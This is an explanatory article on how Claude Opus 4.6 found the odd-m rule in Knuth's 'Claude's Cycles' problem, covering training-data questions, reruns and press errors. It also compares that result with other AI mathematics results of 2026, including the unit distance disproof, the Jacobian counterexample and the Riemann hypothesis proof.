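Claude read the rule from an example that its searches had produced, and simulated annealing is a standard method that anyone could have programmed. The Hacker News user cbovis similarly attributed tireless trial and error to the program that runs a language model in a loop rather than to the model itself. In another thread, opened in late March, vatsachak argued that language models are discovering new mathematics because they are good at "low depth high breadth" problems.

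But a search at m = 3 can only produce a solution for m = 3. Claude had to notice the one-coordinate pattern in that solution and decide what it meant for larger m.

The user zackmorris suggested on Hacker News that the final program is so short that a computer could have found it by trying combinations of operators. A Claude-like rule chooses one of six arrangements for each of 27 combinations of conditions, so there are 6²⁷ such rules, or about 10²¹. Knuth's 760 valid decompositions account for only 4,560 of them, counting every way to number the cycles, so trying these rules blindly is hopeless.

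If each layer may depend only on i or only on j, there are few enough rules to test them all. In a layer that depends on j, one of the three cycles must bump j throughout to avoid merging routes. In each of three cases (j = 0, j = m−1 and neither), there are then two ways to assign i and k to the other two cycles. That makes 3 × 2³ = 24 possibilities, and there are 24 more for i. Six possibilities depend on neither coordinate and appear in both lists, so there are 42 per layer. With three kinds of layer, the total is 42³ = 74,088 rules, which a computer could test at m = 3, 5 and 7 within seconds.

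So zackmorris is right only for someone who already knows which family of rules to search, and Claude identified that family through its observation in exploration 30.

In the final step, from m = 3 to larger m, any of Claude's three options would also have worked. A graph with m = 3 has three layers, and Claude had to choose one as the model for the m−2 middle layers of a larger graph. It chose layer 1. Working out the return maps shows that repeating layer 0 or layer 2 m−2 times instead, and using each of the other two layers once, also gives a valid rule for every odd m. For example, cycle 1 has a clock step of −2 and a total carry of 1 in Claude's rule, and a clock step of 1 and a total carry of −2 if layer 2 is repeated. Both values are units in either case when m is odd.

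"Program search with pattern reading" is a fair description of how Claude found the rule, but it understates the pattern reading. Claude also decided to work in layers, wrote the search programs and gave up on approaches that were not working. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026) singles out Claude's successive reformulations of the problem as mathematically non-trivial.

### Whether the answer was in the training data

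On Hacker News, miroljub dismissed the result as "part of the training set". For that to be true, someone must have published a solution before the model's training data ended in May 2025, but no such publication is known.

The best evidence comes from specialists who surveyed the literature for their own papers. Darijani and colleagues reviewed the known results in 2022. They list Keating's theorem for two directed cycles, but nothing similar for three. In March 2026 Park described the decomposition of three-cycle products as a remaining problem. His survey of September covers more of the work that came close:

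- Bogdanowicz studied decompositions into cycles of equal length and ways to construct single Hamiltonian cycles.
- Stong proved decomposition theorems for products in which every link has an arc in each direction.
- Meng and Huang found conditions that guarantee a decomposition in a wider class of graphs, but showed them to be necessary only when each vertex has two outgoing arcs.

The only constructions for three coordinates that Park cites are from 2026. He may have missed an earlier one, but he had a strong reason to look, since an earlier solution would have made much of his March paper redundant.

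Knuth's draft is another possible source. If an early version with the torus question was in the training data, Claude could have seen the question and perhaps a solution for m = 3, but not a general rule, because Knuth didn't have one.

The course of the session is also evidence against recall. Claude tried 30 other approaches first, including formulas that could not work, and reached the rule through an example its own program had generated. Later solvers, using GPT and Claude, found different rules for odd m. If the models had all memorized one published solution, their rules would probably have been more alike.

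However, much of the method already existed. Mathematicians had worked with layers for decades in the two-coordinate case. Darijani and colleagues credit R. A. Rankin with observing that a Hamiltonian cycle in such a graph must bump the same coordinate throughout a layer. Papers also describe these grids as Cayley digraphs, as Claude did. Claude combined known ideas with standard search methods to get a rule that was new, as far as anyone has found.

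### How hard the problem was

Few people had tried to solve the problem, because only the most attentive readers of Knuth's draft would have noticed it. Knuth and Stappers are the only people known to have worked on it before the session, except possibly Park, who was already preparing his paper when Knuth's note appeared.

New solutions came quickly once the problem became famous. By the end of March, Exocija, Ho, Aquino-Michaels and Park had all produced new rules for odd m, even m or both. All four used language models, though Park used them only for writing and code. This suggests that the problem had stayed unsolved more from lack of attention than from difficulty. The comparison with later solvers is a little unfair to the first one, because people who read Knuth's note knew that a short rule existed for odd m and that layers were the way to find it.

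It was not an easy problem either. Knuth is one of the world's leading experts on combinatorial algorithms, and in several weeks of work he had solved only the case m = 3. But the problem was so obscure that nobody can say how a determined group of specialists would have done on it.

### What the failure on even m shows

Claude succeeded on odd m by extending a simple pattern from a small example. It failed on even m, where Park's parity theorem implies that it could not have found a pattern of that kind in any example.

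A mathematician might have asked why the odd pattern fails, which is how Park came to design a different kind of rule. Claude instead kept searching in its second session and did not find the obstruction. It was capable of this kind of reasoning, since it had shown in the odd case that some of its own approaches could not work, but it did not reason this way where it was most needed.

GPT-5.3-codex succeeded where Claude had failed, producing Ho's rule only two days after Claude's second session. That rule needs a 39-line table, so a model could succeed without finding a tidy pattern.

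### Reruns with other models and methods

Nobody appears to have published a proper success rate, which would require many clean runs with the same model and prompt. The best available evidence is the small experiment by lhl on Hacker News. Together with the original session, it gives the following record for odd m:

| Model | Who ran it | Clean runs described | Found a rule for odd m |
|---|---|---|---|
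| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stappers | 1 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | lhl | 1 | no |
| GPT-5.2 | lhl | 1 | yes, from m = 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | lhl | 1 | yes, from m = 5 |

Opus 4.6 succeeded in one of two attempts, which is compatible with almost any success rate. The attempts also differed, since Stappers restarted and reminded the model while lhl mostly left it alone.

lhl at first announced the spoiled run as a replication in 47 minutes, and another user, pushedx, replied that the model had found Knuth's paper after about 30. Clean tests have since become harder, because the answer has been public since March 2026 and newer models may have seen it in training. The same doubt applies to the run with Gemini 3.7 Flash that Google announced in August.

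A teaching website about Knuth's note uses a different approach, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. An agent trained on the m = 3 graph, which has 27 vertices, succeeds every time when moved to the m = 19 graph, which has 6,859. The page presents this as an exercise on a solved problem and attributes the perfect transfer to the structure of the task. The result is further evidence that small cases contain enough information to solve large ones, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found the rule before anyone knew it.

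### Errors in the coverage

Knuth's problem was recent, although related questions go back decades. Several reports made it seem much older. Logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026) makes this error in its headline, although the article says Knuth had struggled with the problem for weeks. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solves Hamiltonian Cycle Problem* calls it "longstanding".

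Claude found the rule and tested it for five values of m, but it did not prove the theorem. Saying that it did is another common mistake. For example, Rosendahl (2026), in *From the president*, told members of the TeX Users Group that a language model "was able to prove a conjecture".

Claude's rule works only for odd m, but some reports also wrongly claim that Claude solved the problem for every m. Virtual Uncle says it did so "not partially", and the news report that Guninski shared says that Knuth's proof settled "the entire problem". After Knuth's update of 6 March, fs123 announced in *Knuth Claude's Cycles note update* that language models had fully solved the problem. This is roughly correct, but readers could easily mistake it for a statement about Claude, when the first general rule for even m came from an OpenAI model. The entry in Formal Conjectures understates what has been solved,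 because it still describes the even case as open.

Virtual Uncle also says that Knuth gave Claude the problem himself, but Stappers did. Knuth was 88, not 94 as Virtual Uncle says or 86 as a Hacker News commenter wrote. Slides on the website of a Romanian academic institute list Knuth and Claude Opus 4.6 as joint authors, but Knuth is the only author of the note.

The strangest error is in Pulse Augur's *Stanford paper explores Claude's cycles in computational theory*, a summary by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that describes Knuth's note as a study of cyclical patterns in Claude's own behaviour.

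## Its place among the AI mathematics of 2026

Later in 2026, AI systems settled problems far older and more famous than Knuth's. When his note appeared, no AI system had solved a prominent open problem on its own. OpenAI dates the first such case to May.

### What AI had done before the note

Much of the earlier progress consisted of small improvements. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

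In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and Weil deleted the post. After that, mathematicians had good reason to suspect any announcement of this kind. Knuth's note was harder to dismiss, because he had posed the question himself and knew of no general answer.

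### The unit distance conjecture, May

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n−1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more, n^(1+C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Because log log n grows without limit, this exponent approaches 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows.

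The model found arrangements that do. Its proof gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, for some fixed δ > 0. The model did not work out a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

Like Claude's rule, this answer is a construction, but no one could have tested it by running a program for fifty values, as Stappers tested the rule. A finite number of examples cannot establish the long-run exponent, and a factor of n^0.014 is only about 1.2 at a million points. The points also come from elaborate number systems, and proving that suitable ones exist requires deep results in algebraic number theory. The model therefore had to supply a proof with its construction, whereas Claude supplied only the rule and Knuth was able to write the proof within days.

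The problem was also much better known than Knuth's. Noga Alon of Princeton believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. People chose it as part of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using as a test, but OpenAI says the model solved it autonomously.

Outside mathematicians then checked the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version, with reflections by all nine authors. Bloom, who had rebutted the claim of October 2025, asked whether the result had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. His answer was "a moderated yes", because the result showed that number theory has much more to offer discrete geometry than people had suspected.

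Claude's rule does less well by Bloom's standard. It showed that a short rule exists for every odd m, which nobody had known. But its use of layers was already a familiar idea, and Park's later theorem for all dimensions uses a different method.

Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, another of the nine, called the unit distance result the first autonomously produced AI result that he found "exciting in itself". Litt did not mention Knuth's problem, but his comparison covers it, so either he did not count Claude's rule as autonomous or he found it interesting mainly as a sign of what was coming. The second view is reasonable, since few mathematicians had been waiting for the answer.

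### The Jacobian conjecture, July

The closest parallel to Knuth's problem came on 19 July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had published in 1939. Alpöge credited the counterexample to the company's model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps that turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of a map is computed from its derivatives. Near any point where the determinant is not zero, the map is invertible, so different points land on different points. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points land on the same point, however far apart they are.

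Fable's map takes (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)
- y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The first of these is immediate, because every term that contains x or y vanishes. At the second point xy = −3/2, so 1+xy and 4+3xy both equal −1/2. The three coordinates are then

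- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, discussed the example two days later on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He called checking it "an extremely quick verification" but wrote that the construction looks like "a massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant can have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero, but the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao gives 1,299 and 120. The first is a slip, and the second counts one coordinate of the map instead of three.) He concluded that such a map is "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

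Both Knuth's problem and this one were hard to solve, but their solutions were easy to test. Claude's rule was much easier to find by searching than Fable's map, because the right family of rules is small enough to test in full. No comparable shortcut is known for the map.

Fable's map needed less further work than Claude's rule. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture, so the short calculation was enough, whereas Claude's rule covers infinitely many graphs and still needed Knuth's proof. The counterexample also settles every higher dimension, because a map can leave any additional variables unchanged. Only the two-variable case is still open. By contrast, Park needed about six months to extend the solution of Knuth's problem from three dimensions to all of them.

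The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that someone had already checked the counterexample in Lean by the time he woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it independently in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

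Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem, but his announcement left it unclear how Fable had arrived at the map. Mathew told Roytburg that people could see that the result was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Knuth had included such a story in his note from the start, with the formulas that failed and the old example that Claude came back to.

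In his post, Tao gives part of the missing explanation for Fable's map. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, so it can be written in three ways as a linear polynomial times a quadratic. This is why the map can send three points to the same point. If the linear polynomial and the quadratic share no root, it remains clear which roots belong to each of them after a small change to the cubic, so the map is invertible nearby. It is still surprising that a suitable three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

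### From a new bound to the Riemann hypothesis

An Anthropic experiment in August was run more like Stappers's session. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture states that the zeros of the zeta function that determine how the prime numbers are distributed all lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of those zeros.

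Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It raised the proven share to 67.2 percent by combining existing results in a new way, but did not prove the hypothesis. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Stappers's interventions in the odd case were also non-mathematical, but he reminded Claude to keep notes instead of encouraging it. Gómez-Serrano had also noticed that encouragement seemed to help AlphaEvolve, but did not know why.

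Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the new bound, two outside experts examined Claude's paper, and Claude also wrote a formal proof in Lean. The company didn't expect the techniques in this result to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Progress in mathematics accelerated that autumn. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covered an internal OpenAI model's solution to another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

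On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes his statement that "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Alpöge presents himself as the discoverer and Claude as a collaborator, while Knuth wrote that Claude had solved his problem. This wording reflects how the work was done in each case. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude is not known to have had any such direction in the odd case of Knuth's problem.

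The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no human-readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. As recently as July, Buzzard told Roytburg that language models could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because they tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text.

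A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
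4. The proof is valid. Several separate checking programs accepted it, including two with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Knuth's problem raised the same questions on a much smaller scale. Its formal statement takes a few lines, and a patient reader can follow the whole proof on paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have to rely on the checkers for now, and Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. For Knuth's problem, Exocija and Park had simpler rules for odd m, with proofs, within weeks of Knuth's note.

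Formal checking had also become much easier since March, when Morrison translated Knuth's short proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of that theorem in eleven days in August. The final version contains 29,511 theorems, and the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were checking a known result.

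### The results side by side

| Result | Open since | What the AI produced | What people contributed | How people checked it | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth's cycles, odd m (February) | Shortly before; two people known to have tried | A rule | The question, reminders and the proof | Tests up to m = 101, written proof, Lean | Claude Opus 4.6, public |
| Unit distances (May) | 1946; most specialists had tried | A construction with a proof | The choice of problem, a shorter proof and an explicit exponent | Review by outside mathematicians | Internal OpenAI model |
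| Jacobian conjecture (July) | 1939; many had tried | A counterexample | The suggestion of the problem and a later explanation | Direct calculation, Lean, Isabelle | Claude Fable 5 |
| Share of zeta zeros on the line (August) | Decades of gradual improvement | A better bound, with a proof | The challenge and encouragement | Review by mathematicians inside and outside Anthropic, Lean | Unreleased version of Claude |
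| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 1859; generations had tried | A proof, jointly with Alpöge | Months of expert guidance | Lean and several other checkers | Claude |

Knuth's problem is the newest and least famous of the five. It is also the only one for which someone else still had to prove the AI's answer.

People posed the question in every case. Buzzard told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at posing questions, and that theirs are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He also said that famous problems are named after the people who posed them, not those who settled them. Knuth did the opposite when he called his note *Claude's Cycles*. In The Washington Post (2026), Lauren Williams of Harvard rejects the idea that mathematicians simply draw conjectures from a box and try to prove them. The torus problem supports her point. It existed only because Knuth had solved a small case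 for his book and wondered whether the answer was part of a pattern.

### Why the Knuth case was still notable

Claude Opus 4.6 was publicly available, so a reader who doubted Knuth's story could give the same problem to the same model, as lhl did within days. Outsiders could not do this with the unreleased models behind the unit distance and zeta function results. However, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, and nobody has properly done the same for Knuth's problem.

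Claude's session was also short, at about an hour and 31 explorations. The August work on the zeta function took 31 million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), and the Riemann hypothesis took months. But an hour soon stopped being remarkable. OpenAI released 377 results in October, and Torres cites a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt.

Knuth's independence was more unusual. The laboratories or their employees announced most of the year's other major results, but Knuth worked for neither company. He had posed the problem, worked on it for several weeks without solving it and openly criticised language models, and he wrote the proof himself. Readers therefore did not have to rely on a company's account of what its product had done. The value of an independent account became clearer when rumours about the origins of the Navier–Stokes proof circulated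 among mathematicians before its announcement. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Knuth's note also showed how Claude had worked. A reader with little mathematics can trace 27 vertices with a pencil and see why an attempt failed and why the last one worked. Fuller records appeared that year. OpenAI published an abridged version of its model's reasoning in May, and Anthropic released detailed transcripts of the zeta function sessions in August, but the transcripts are long and much of the mathematics in them is accessible only to specialists.
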